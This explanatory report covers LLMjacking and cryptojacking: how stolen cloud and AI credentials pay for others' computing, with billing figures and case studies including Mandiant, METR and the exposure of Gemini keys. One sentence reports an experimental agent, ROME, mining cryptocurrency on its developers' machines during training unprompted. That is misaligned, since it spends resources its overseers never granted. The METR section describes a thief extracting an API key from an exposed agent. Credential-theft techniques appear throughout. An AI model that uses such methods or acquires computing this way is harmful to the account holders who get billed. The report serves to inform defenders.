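# Stolen and free computing power for AI agents: LLMjacking, cryptojacking and fake accounts

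## Who pays for an AI agent's computing, and why the payer may be someone else

In 2026 an underground service was selling unlimited use of advanced AI models for about $60 a month. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported one incident in which a company was billed almost $1 million for this use, though it had agreed to none of it.

The case comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which describes break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to large language models without permission. It raises the wider question of who pays for an AI agent's computing. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that repairs a company's software reads files, runs programs, looks at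 the results and tries again, and each step costs money. Usually the principal pays, so the principal's budget may limit what the agent can do.

### What an agent uses

For many agents the main expense is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Providers usually charge for both the text the model reads and the text it writes, measured in tokens of about three quarters of an English word. The security company Palo Alto Networks points out that newer and more complex models cost more per token, and that automated processes feed a model's output back to it with further prompts. This loop makes agents expensive. If each step adds *a* tokens to the record of the task, and the model rereads the whole record every time, then after *n* steps it has read *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 1,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, the model reads about 5 million tokens, though the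 record is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers often discount text the model has just processed, and developers trim the record as it grows, so real bills rise more slowly than this, but a long task still costs much more than a short one.

Besides inference, an agent needs a machine to run the programs it writes, storage for files, and network addresses, the numbers that computers use to find one another on the internet and that websites use to tell visitors apart. For some tasks it also needs money to buy things such as a dataset or a web domain. A principal can also run an openly published model on its own hardware and pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens. A cloud account can supply nearly everything here except general spending money, which is why a hijacked account is so useful to whoever controls it.

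### Credentials, meters and quotas

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US government's standards institute, is the standard definition. It describes a service in which customers order computing without dealing with anyone at the provider, the supply often looks unlimited to them, and the provider meters what they use. This is convenient for honest customers, but it also means that a very large order can go through without a person looking at it.

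The provider's system checks a credential, which is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, an access token or an API key. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. In *LLMjacking*, the security engineer David (2026) compares it to a credit card number, since anyone who has it can spend on the account. Session tokens, which keep a user signed in, carry a similar risk. A thief who copies one can act as the user without logging in, according to Kirk (2026) in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a study of the trade by the identity company Okta. Thieves can get credentials through phishing, leaked source code, badly configured systems and keys left visible in the code of a web page or app, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises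 Up to $1 Million* (2026).

Cloud and AI providers usually charge for computing after it is used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, bills monthly under its customer agreement of June 2026, though it reserves the right to bill sooner if it suspects fraud or doubts that the customer will pay. According to Palo Alto Networks, many AI providers set no limit on the tokens an account can consume, because they don't want to interrupt work whose size nobody can predict. They charge for the tokens at the end of the billing cycle, in effect selling on credit. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*, by contrast, describes credits that customers of the AI company Anthropic buy in advance, with a ceiling of $5,000 a month for one class of customer in December 2025. A thief who steals a key to a prepaid account can spend only the balance, unless the account is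 set to top up automatically.

When computing is sold on credit, something other than the customer's cash has to limit use. This is often a quota, the most a provider lets an account use in a given time. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests, tokens read and tokens written per minute, which apply to a whole organisation and rise with its tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* adds a monthly spending cap for each of the three standard tiers. Google has a similar system for its Gemini models. Stephen and Babar (2026) explain in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that each tier has a maximum monthly spend, and that Google moves an account up automatically as its use grows and its payment history lengthens.

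A record of paid bills is some evidence of how much money an account's owner has, but the actual amount may be very different. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, an account that fully uses a quota of one million tokens a minute runs up $10 a minute, or $14,400 a day, whether its owner has $500 in the bank or $500 million. A monthly cap would eventually stop this, but the cap, like the quota, depends on the account's tier.

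A small software firm that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini was billed $82,314 after someone else used its API key for 48 hours, according to a Reddit post by the owner reported in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. That is about 38 years of the firm's usual spending, and the owner expected bankruptcy if Google insisted on payment. The owner is the only source for the story, but it fits the way the billing works, because charges on the key were not limited to what the firm usually spent or could afford.

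Customers can set some spending limits of their own. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* distinguishes a budget that only sends alerts from a spend cap that pauses the service. The alerts don't stop spending, though the word "budget" may suggest that they do. Spend caps are available for four services, and each cap covers one service in one project. A cap takes effect after a delay, and the customer owes any charges that accrue in the meantime. Stephen and Babar put the delay at about ten minutes for the version in Google's developer console.

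So a stolen key is worth roughly as much computing as its quota allows. A large company with a long record of paid bills tends to have a higher quota than a newcomer. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a forecast by Google's analysts that criminals will "rapidly siphon enterprise quotas" and leave the victims with the charges.

### The budget claim

The expectation that money limits agents can be set out as a short argument, the budget claim:

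1. What an agent can do grows with the computing and money it has.
2. That computing and money come from its principal.
3. So a principal's budget limits what its agent can do.

Premise 1 is fairly modest. With more computing, an agent can work longer, try more approaches to a problem, or run more copies of itself at once. The argument does not depend on twice the computing yielding twice the results.

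"Come from" in premise 2 can be read two ways. A principal who gives an agent a stolen key has, in a sense, supplied the agent's computing, but not out of the principal's own budget. The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the principal *pays* for the computing, at roughly the price the provider charges.

Let *B* be the principal's budget, *p* the provider's price for a unit of computing, and *f* the rising function in premise 1, which relates the amount of computing to what the agent can do with it. If premise 2 is true, the agent has at most *B*/*p* units and can do at most *f*(*B*/*p*). If the agent also gets *X* units at someone else's expense, the limit rises to *f*(*B*/*p* + *X*), and even a principal with no money has *X* units. If the principal instead buys stolen access from a reseller at a lower price, *q*, the limit is *f*(*B*/*q*). The subscriber who pays $60 a month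 is in this second position until the access fails. That subscriber's budget still limits the agent, but it buys much more computing than it would at the provider's prices.

How large *X* gets, how far *q* falls below *p* and how long either lasts are questions of fact. Some people who follow these crimes think the amounts matter especially for agents. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers seek an advantage of scale over defenders and get it "with agentic tools and by stealing tokens from unwitting third parties" (quoted in Sugue). He expects cheap, autonomous attacks to follow if companies don't secure their accounts.

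### Four ways the second premise can fail

Someone other than the principal can end up paying in at least four ways. They differ in who pays and in what, if anything, the payer agreed to.

| How the agent gets its computing | Who pays | Who consented, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | The account holder | Nobody: the holder never let the user in |
| Borrowed without permission | The employer or university that holds the account | The holder gave the user access, but for other work |
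| Free by deception | The provider | The provider agreed to a free offer or to credit, on false information |
| Left open | The server's owner | Nobody: the owner set no lock, but gave no permission either |

When someone uses stolen access to a cloud account, the victim is liable for the bill under the contract with the provider. An AWS customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, unless AWS has broken the agreement. A provider may choose to forgive a fraudulent bill and absorb the loss, but the customer has to ask. Palo Alto Networks, which responds to such thefts, found that victims have very little recourse.

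Borrowing without permission starts with legitimate access. For example, a doctoral student might have a login to a university's cloud account for climate modelling and use it at night to run an agent that trades shares. The university pays for this use without having consented to it, though no one has broken in or stolen a key. The clause in the AWS agreement that covers thieves also covers employees. Such use is probably harder to spot than a stranger's, since the account holder expects to see the student there. If the student graduates and keeps using the login, the university's consent has ended and the case becomes theft.

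When computing is free by deception, the account belongs to the person who uses it or to an invented person. No one else receives an unexpected bill. The provider bears the cost, because it has given away a trial or promotional credit, or has let a customer run up charges that the customer never meant to pay. Kirk divides the whole underground market in the same way, into takeovers of real accounts and fake sign-ups. Using an ordinary free trial is not deception, since the provider offers it in the hope of gaining a paying customer. It becomes deception when one person claims the offer many times under different names. The AWS agreement, for example, normally allows only one account per email address and forbids any use intended to avoid fees or exceed quotas.

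An open server answers requests from anyone, without requiring a credential. The owner pays for the electricity and loses capacity, or pays model fees if the server passes requests on to a paid service. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports one campaign against unprotected AI systems, in December 2025 and January 2026, in which the security firm Pillar counted about 35,000 sessions. Using an open server is perhaps morally the same as theft, but it differs in practice from using a stolen credential because the user doesn't impersonate anyone. Someone who uses a company's API key found in public code is posing as that company, so the access is stolen even if the company was careless.

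The grey-market services that Kirk examined resell computing from hijacked accounts in some cases and from hoarded free credits in others. A buyer who sees only a low price may not know which, or may not realise that the offer breaks the provider's terms. The classification depends on where the computing originally came from, regardless of who has bought it since. It is the same whether a person obtains the computing for an agent or the agent obtains it for itself.

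### Unaffordable computing and refused access

Theft can give a person computing that they cannot afford, or access that a provider refuses to sell them at any price. Reports of LLMjacking tend not to distinguish between these two cases, but the distinction is necessary for the budget claim.

Sysdig, the cloud security company that named LLMjacking, reported both motives in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Some people wanted to use models for free, and some sellers served buyers who were in sanctioned countries or whom an AI service had banned. Two years later, Palo Alto Networks also traced the grey market to the price of the best models and the rules about where companies may sell them. Users in China have no direct access to the leading American models because one side or the other blocks it, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that some get round the restriction.

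One way to separate users who are barred from buying computing from those who can't afford it is to ask whether they would buy at the ordinary price if the provider offered. A well-funded firm in a sanctioned country would, and it would then pay for its agents' computing itself. Such a firm may buy stolen access for years, but this isn't evidence about whether a poor principal can get beyond its means, because the firm never lacked money. A hobbyist who wants to run a hundred agents on a student's income would have to decline, so stolen computing lets the hobbyist run agents that the budget couldn't cover. People who could pay but would rather not fall in between. They are closer to the hobbyist than one might think, since they can spend what they save on inference on machines or more inference.

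Many buyers want both to save money and to get past a refusal. Palo Alto Networks describes developers who come to the grey market for cheap tokens, and warns that rival states can use the same services to train their own models on the output of the best American ones, at a fraction of the usual development cost. A state that does this achieves both aims. Sellers have little reason to ask customers why they buy, so a count of a reseller's customers cannot by itself show how many were short of money.

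## Cryptojacking: mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts

Thieves have for years made money from hijacked cloud accounts by using the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which security companies call cryptojacking. The practice is older than LLMjacking, and because it produces money, researchers can compare what a thief earned with what the computing cost. For stolen AI use, they often have only the victim's bill.

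### Why mining suits stolen machines

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep the record of payments in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Monero. Each holds a copy of the record, and they compete to add to it. To win a round, a computer has to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the only practical way to find one is to guess repeatedly. The winner gets newly issued coins. Since one machine might guess for years without winning, most miners join a pool, which shares out the coins according to how much guessing each member has done.

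Mining suits a thief well because it takes processing power and a thin network connection, but no data, no customers and not much skill once the software is running. The machines don't depend on one another, so a hundred small ones spread across ten victims' accounts do about as well as one large one, and if a victim shuts some down, the others keep running. The pool sends the coins to a wallet, whose address is a string of characters with no name attached.

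Cryptojackers usually choose Monero. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), an analysis for Sysdig, gives two reasons. Monero conceals its transactions, so investigators have trouble following the coins once they leave the mining pool. It is also the most valuable privacy coin that an ordinary processor can mine, and most cloud machines have no graphics chips. According to Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, honest miners generally prefer graphics chips because they are more profitable, but the scale of the cloud can make ordinary processors profitable too.

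Mining on cloud machines is profitable for someone who doesn't have to pay for them. An honest miner buys hardware and electricity, and stops when the coins are worth less than they cost to produce. BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* explains that a stolen business account removes those costs. An honest cloud customer mines only if an hour of machine time yields coins worth more than the hour's rent. A thief needs the coins to cover only the thief's own expenses, such as the price of a stolen password. One password can give access to thousands of machine-hours, which brings the thief's expenses per hour close to zero, so almost any yield is enough.

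### From a stolen credential to a bill

Attackers mostly get in through weak or missing credentials and software flaws. Of the compromised machines that Google examined in 2021, 48% had weak or missing passwords or ran services that required no credentials, and 26% had a flaw in third-party software, according to Neowin's *Google Cloud instances are being hacked to mine crypto*. By the second half of 2025, software flaws had become more common than weak credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes 44.5% of break-ins of all kinds on its platform to flaws in software that customers had installed, and 27.2% to weak or absent credentials.

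The next step depends on what access the intruder has. A flaw in one program may give control of a single machine, which limits the thief to that machine's processor. In the spring of 2024, for example, one group broke into databases left exposed to the internet and mined Monero there, according to Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025). A credential with wide powers over a whole account is far more useful, since the thief can order new machines up to the account's quota. In either case the thief has reason to start at once, because the owner may close the access at any moment. *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* (Mechler and Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that intruders on Google's cloud sometimes downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in, so the work is presumably automated.

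AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and affected multiple customers. The attackers had valid credentials with near-administrator privileges. They checked how many machines each account's quotas allowed and what the credentials let them do. They then launched computing resources through two Amazon services and were mining within ten minutes of getting into an account.

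In one service, the attackers created dozens of clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. In the other, they set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, for a total of 280 machines at first and almost 14,000 at most. When the groups had used up the quota available to them, the attackers ordered more machines directly to use the rest.

The attackers also turned on deletion protection for the new machines. Victims had to turn it off before they could delete the machines, which could disrupt automatic clean-up. Meanwhile, Amazon's monitoring had detected logins from unfamiliar networks and connections to mining sites. Customers without such monitoring may well learn of the mining from their bill.

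Amazon shared its findings with The Hacker News (2025) ahead of publication in December. The findings don't include the number of victims or the size of their losses. The attackers' packaged mining software had more than 100,000 downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many customers were affected, because one attack can cause many downloads.

A group that Google calls TRIPLESTRENGTH mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts. Google Cloud found that the group at first used stolen logins to order machines. Later it took over accounts with high privileges, added its own accounts as billing contacts on the victims' projects, and used the extra permissions to set up large amounts of computing power. At least some of the logins came from malware that copies passwords and session data from infected computers. The group also took part in ransomware attacks, and people linked to it advertised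 access to servers at several cloud companies.

### What a mined dollar costs

The best-known figure on cryptojacking is that the victim pays about $53 for every $1 the thief earns. Sysdig published it in September 2022, and Lang traces it to the company's study of TeamTNT, a group active since late 2019 that may consist of one person.

The researchers collected samples of TeamTNT's mining software, recovered ten Monero wallets and traced payments of about 40 coins to them, worth about $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. They also tested many kinds of rented Amazon machines and found that mining a single coin cost a median of $11,000 in machine time. Faster machines were more expensive, roughly in proportion to their speed. At the median cost, mining the coins, a little under 40 in total, would have cost about $430,000, or $53 for every $1 the coins were worth.

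So the $430,000 was calculated, not added up from invoices. TeamTNT probably had wallets that Sysdig never found, but they would hardly change the ratio, because mining more coins would have taken proportionally more machine time. The ratio depends much more on the price of Monero. If the coin had been worth twice as much and no harder to mine, the ratio would have been about 27 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that every victim pays Amazon's price for the machine time. TeamTNT often broke into servers that were already running, and a customer who rents a server by the hour generally pays the same whether it is idle or busy. Such a victim gets a slower server, and perhaps a higher electricity bill if they own it, but may see no extra charge for the machine time. The ratio fits much better when the thief orders new machines, as in the campaign that Amazon described. Even there, some of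 the machines came from Amazon's discounted spare capacity and some had graphics chips, so the victims' cost per dollar mined probably differed from $53 and may have been well below it.

The order of magnitude is still believable. Miners compete with each other, and the legitimate ones use cheap electricity and hardware chosen for the job. Someone who mines on general-purpose machines at a cloud company's retail price is bound to do badly against them.

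### A poor way to enlarge a budget

At 53 to 1, $100,000 of stolen computing yields about $1,900 in cash. A thief would have to run up $5.3 million in charges to make $100,000.

For the budget claim, mining should be compared with using the same computing directly. Mining adds to *B*, the budget, while running an agent on the stolen account adds to *X*, the computing that someone else pays for. If the hijacked account can run AI models, $100,000 of use comes to 10 billion tokens, again at the invented price of $10 per million. The $1,900 from mining buys 190 million. A principal who mines cryptocurrency to pay for computing therefore loses about 98% of what was stolen.

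Mining also earns money slowly. If the 280 machines in Amazon's example cost $1 an hour each (also an invented price), they would add $6,720 a day to the victim's bill and earn the thief about $127, roughly a day's pay in a modest job. A thief can do this to many victims at once, but each additional victim adds another chance of discovery.

Mining can still make sense because not every hijacked account can run a good model. The owner may never have enabled one, and ordinary processors run large models very slowly, so the alternative to earning $1,900 from mining may be nothing. A miner also keeps the coins already paid out when the victim closes the account, whereas an agent running on that account stops. The miner can then spend the coins on things that a cloud account doesn't supply.

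Many thieves just want money. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that attackers were using AI gateways, programs that pass requests on to AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers apparently had expensive AI access within reach through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, but they mined cryptocurrency instead.

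### The arrest in Ukraine

A small yield per machine can add up across enough machines. On 9 January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in the southern city of Mykolaiv and searched three properties. He is believed to have mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, according to a Europol statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). *Ukrainian authorities arrest 29-year-old cryptojacker* (crypto.news) reports that, according to the police, he had broken into 1,500 accounts with automated tools. *Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine* (Constantinescu, 2024) adds that he allegedly used hacked accounts to create a million virtual servers, which are rented machines that run as software on a provider's hardware.

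These are investigators' allegations, not court findings. If they are right, he earned about $1,300 per account and $2 per server, so most of the servers probably did not run for long. At Sysdig's ratio, the computing would have cost about $106 million, or $71,000 per account. Nobody has reported a loss of that size, and the ratio may not apply to his machines or his choice of coin. Still, the victims very likely lost far more than he gained.

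The man ran the scheme for about two years, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* reports that the cloud provider went to Europol with information about the hijacked accounts in January 2023, a year before the arrest. The provider may have closed many of the accounts in the meantime, but finding the person who hijacked them took much longer.

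Mining is a wasteful way to enlarge a budget, but the proceeds are not always small. An income of a million dollars a year would pay for a great deal of inference at the provider's ordinary price. In this case, mining required a supply of accounts that few people could assemble, and anyone who could would have got much more computing for an agent by using suitable accounts directly.

### How often thieves choose to mine

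Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) reports that attackers had used 43 of 50 recently compromised machines on Google's cloud (86%) to mine cryptocurrency. They had used 10% to scan the internet for other vulnerable systems and 8% to attack other targets, with some machines serving more than one purpose. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) quotes Google as saying that mining was the motive for 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024.

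These figures appear to fall steadily, but they aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 figure counts machines in a small sample, while the two later figures count intrusions by motive. The categories change again after that. Google Cloud's chart of what intruders did in the second half of 2024 has no entry for mining. Its largest entry, at 62.2%, is for attempts to move from one system to others, which either a miner or a spy might make. For the second half of 2025, Google Cloud reports that intruders went after data in 73% of the cloud-related incidents that its investigators handled. This figure can't simply extend the series, because companies are probably more likely to call in investigators over stolen records than over an inflated bill.

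Mining continues. Google Cloud found that in late 2025 some attackers installed miners within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. All of these shares may also overstate mining somewhat, because it is hard to hide. It keeps processors busy and can push up the bill, whereas a spy who copies files may leave no trace that the owner notices. Lang likewise suggests that espionage went undetected in 2022 while miners were caught.

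In 2021, most of the thieves in Google's sample used the general-purpose computers they had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, which probably earned them a few cents for each dollar of machine time. They presumably had no more profitable use for a processor. A thief who can run a capable AI model or sell access to one has a better option, so the 2021 figures are a weak guide to what that thief will do.

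### Mining on an employer's machines

Some people mine cryptocurrency without breaking into anything. They use fake or unpaid accounts, at the provider's expense, or machines they already have permission to use for something else. In February 2018 Russian security officers detained several engineers at the nuclear weapons research centre in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow, on suspicion of trying to mine cryptocurrency with the centre's computers. The centre's press service confirmed to the Interfax news agency that staff had tried to use its computers for private purposes, including mining.

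The engineers already had access to the centre's systems, so this is borrowed computing. An experimental AI agent called ROME later mined cryptocurrency on its developers' machines during training without being told to.

A laboratory that owns its supercomputer gets no itemised cloud bill, so a few hours of unauthorised work could go unnoticed among the legitimate jobs. However, miners need an outside connection to collect their reward. The Sarov supercomputer was supposed to stay off the internet for security reasons, and according to Russian press reports, the attempt to connect it alerted the centre's security department.

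## LLMjacking: running AI models on a victim's bill

Cryptocurrency mining earns a thief about two cents per dollar of stolen computing. A thief who instead uses the victim's account to run an AI model gets the full dollar's worth of output, and can do so without ordering any machines, using only a credential that the provider will accept.

### How credentials leak

Programmers share code on public sites such as GitHub and sometimes leave a key in a file. Thieves search these sites automatically. The security firm Entro Labs deliberately posted working Amazon keys on GitHub and on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Strangers began to probe the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest (GBHackers, 2025), so a programmer who notices the mistake an hour later is probably too late.

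Other keys come from servers with known flaws. In the first case of LLMjacking that Sysdig described, thieves broke into a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and took the cloud credentials they found there (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking: Stolen Cloud Credentials Used in New AI Attack*). The owner had had about three years to fix the flaw, which had been public since 2021.

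Attackers also target software built for AI, because it often holds keys to several model providers. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on several such programs. In one attack, intruders altered RAGFlow, which companies use to build AI tools that search their documents, to capture each new provider key the owner entered. An owner who replaced a stolen key would then have given the intruders the new one too.

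Victims sometimes install the malware themselves. In March 2026 someone inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, through another program it relies on. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, counts 434,000 exposed software pipelines. Nobody has published how many of the exposed keys thieves went on to use. In May 2026, JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) described malware that tricks people into running it and then collects their AI keys. Only three of 93 antivirus products flagged it as suspicious at the time.

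A thief can also take over a session that someone else has already opened. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 did this with a web page that posed as a portal for joining a circle of AI users. According to The Hacker News, the page sent visitors to the real AI service and got them to paste back data containing an active access token. With the token, the group could get in without a password or the second check that many services require at login.

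*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2026, intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. A cloud credential can be much more useful to a thief than a key to one AI service, which lets the thief send requests to a model. If the credential has broad permissions, it may also let the thief create more keys and turn on services that the owner has never used.

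### Testing a key and switching on models

Thieves with many stolen credentials don't know at first which ones work or what they give access to. In Sysdig's first case, the thieves had a script that could check a credential against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. At this stage, they found out which models a credential could reach and what quotas applied without running any real queries. They also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts and answers, which would have let the owner see what they were doing. A group that Markovic describes tested keys from GitHub with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

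In 2024, Amazon Bedrock customers had to request access to each model. Amazon approved some requests automatically and required a short form for others. Brucato thought this would slow thieves down but not stop them. In his case, the thieves targeted models that were already available to the account. Four months later, Sysdig had seen other thieves try to enable models themselves, and at least one attempt had succeeded.

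By 2026 this was common, and in several of Mandiant's cases the victim had never activated the AI services, Sugue reports. UNC6993 tried to create extra keys and enabled AI services in its victims' projects, and the charges quickly passed $100,000. Another intruder signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models, and monitored the provider's billing page to see how much the victims owed. Both cases appear in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

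An LLMjacker can target a company that doesn't use AI, because the company's cloud account can still order AI services and the company has a record of paying its bills. Many people who have never bought a model token could therefore be billed for a stranger's agent.

Some thieves rent the chips instead and run an openly published model on them. In April 2026, an attacker with an exposed GitHub token started high-performance graphics machines at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. Google also suspects an allegedly China-linked group of running open models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where no model provider can see the prompts. This is closer to cryptojacking, since the thief has to order machines and the victim is billed for them by the hour.

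### Why the bill grows faster than in mining

A miner runs up the bill by ordering machines. At the invented price of $1 an hour, about 4,200 machines running for a day would cost the victim $100,000. The attackers in Amazon's cryptomining case started with 280.

The provider already runs the model on large groups of expensive chips that many customers share, and the thief's requests join the queue. The bill depends on the amount of text, so a thief can raise it immediately by sending longer requests or more of them. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, running up a $100,000 bill in a day would take about 7 million tokens a minute. That rate exceeds many quotas, but a thief can still reach the same bill by using a more expensive model, several regions or several accounts.

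Finding a use for so much text may be harder. One person chatting with a model could not use anything close to 7 million tokens a minute. The agent in the earlier example reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps. Those tokens would cost $50, so $100,000 would pay for about 2,000 such tasks. Bills of this size require automated work or many users, and thieves often get the users by reselling access.

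In one of Mandiant's cases, a supplier to a resale service made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Markovic links these requests to the bill of almost $1 million. If they account for all of it, each cost about $2, enough for 200,000 tokens at the invented price. That would be very long for a chat message, but an agent that sends its whole record back to the model at every step could reach it. Some of the bill may also have built up before or after those eight hours.

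### Sysdig's $46,080 a day

The best-known early estimate of what LLMjacking can cost is Sysdig's, from May 2024. Brucato worked it out for Claude 2, a model from Anthropic that Amazon offered through Bedrock. Amazon charged $0.008 for every 1,000 tokens the model read and $0.024 for every 1,000 it wrote. Brucato took the average, $0.016. The starting quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, and he assumed that the thief could use it in four regions, which are separate groups of Amazon data centres:

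- 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per 1,000 tokens comes to $8 a minute.
- $8 a minute for 24 hours comes to $11,520 a day in one region.
- Four regions come to $46,080 a day.

This figure is a maximum. A thief would reach it only by using the full quota in all four regions every minute of the day, and Brucato reports no victim who received such a bill.

The average price is also accurate only if the model writes as much as it reads, and agents read far more than they write. If the model read nine tokens for every one it wrote, the same quota would cost about $27,600 a day. But Brucato used the quota for a new customer, and an established one may have a higher limit. His figure is best read as the most a thief could run up on one model in an ordinary new account, with a fairly even mix of reading and writing.

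In September 2024 Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. The company estimated that such models might cost two or three times as much, which gives a range of about $92,000 to $138,000 a day. Like the earlier figure, this is a calculation, and it holds only if the thief can use about as many tokens of the new model as of the old one.

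### The surge in the summer of 2024

The September report also has data on thieves' activity. For several months they sent a few hundred requests a day to Bedrock. Then they sent 61,000 within three hours on 11 July, and 15,000 more on 24 July. Sysdig described July as a tenfold increase, but these two bursts made up about nine tenths of the 85,000 or so requests it recorded, and a few thieves could have caused them. The number of network addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year, which is somewhat better evidence that more people had joined in, though one person can use many addresses.

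Sysdig could read some of the prompts because some thieves hadn't checked whether the account recorded them. One user was working in Russian on a university project, a chatbot that would give students their timetables and grades. Names in the text indicated that the user was at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig therefore counts the case as an example of evading sanctions.

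The prompts don't show whether the student could have afforded the access if Amazon had sold it. It is also unclear how common this motive was. Of about 4,800 prompts that Sysdig analysed, 80% were in English, 10% were in Korean, and the rest were in Russian and at least four other languages. The sample doesn't suggest that sanctions caused most of the demand, although people in Russia may have written some of the English prompts.

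### What Mandiant found in 2026

Google's report of November 2026 is the best evidence so far that losses are now as large as the estimates. Muncaster reports that Mandiant had seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that totals at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google writes that costs can reach six digits in "a matter of hours". TechRadar's article on the report puts the time at six minutes, but nothing that the trade press quotes from the report supports that figure.

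These amounts come from investigations of real break-ins, so they are much stronger evidence than estimates based on a price list. But they are the worst cases among victims whose losses were serious enough to bring in investigators. Press accounts of the report don't give the number of victims or a typical loss, so it's unclear what share of the victims the two $1 million bills represent.

Google also noticed that groups had specialised, with some breaking into accounts and others running the resale services, which it calls LLM mixers. In one investigation, it saw two groups cooperating in this way. Someone who wants cheap inference for an agent can therefore buy it without knowing how to break into accounts.

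### Three weeks at METR

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026, a thief used about $600,000 of its credit with a model developer. METR (2026) published an unusually frank account of how this happened, one of the most detailed on LLMjacking.

A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal rented server. The server was meant to require a Google login, but the researcher had built the app with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the agents. METR suspects the thief was looking through newly registered websites for amateurish AI projects that might contain keys. The thief then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it.

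Over the next three weeks, the thief used an average of about $29,000 worth of inference a day. METR's staff missed it partly because they run huge tests themselves and were used to strange error messages from overloaded services. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert them, and METR had no way at the time to cap spending on this kind of key.

The developer had given METR the credits to support its research, so the loss fell on the developer. The thief got inference that would have cost a paying customer about $600,000, though providing it probably cost the developer less. A thief who had instead mined cryptocurrency with $600,000 of machine time would have ended up with roughly $11,000.

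METR was attacked again in May, this time by people who appeared to want money and may have been after access to the most advanced models. They used agents heavily to search for weaknesses. As far as METR can tell, they failed, but stolen computing could grow this way if agents help find the credentials for running more agents.

### Google keys that began to work for Gemini

A key can also become valuable without anyone mishandling it. In February 2026, Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, reported that this had happened to thousands of Google's customers.

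Google Cloud used the same type of API key to identify which project to bill and to grant access to Gemini. For years before Gemini launched, Google had told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret, and its Maps instructions had them paste a key into the public code of a web page. When someone later turned on Gemini in a project, the project's existing keys could start working for Gemini too, and Google sent no warning. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon gives the example of a developer who puts a Maps key on a website. About three years later, a colleague turns on Gemini for an experiment, and anyone who copies the key from the page can then run Gemini at the company's expense.

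Leon and his colleagues searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that were open to this abuse. Their owners included banks, security companies and recruiters. One key belonged to Google and had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Many of the owners had done exactly what the provider told them to do, so the usual advice to be more careful with keys doesn't address their case.

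Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the problem as a bug a week later, in December 2025, and began to block the exposed keys. From 19 June 2026, Gemini rejected unrestricted keys of the old type, and Google planned to have it reject all old-type keys by September, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

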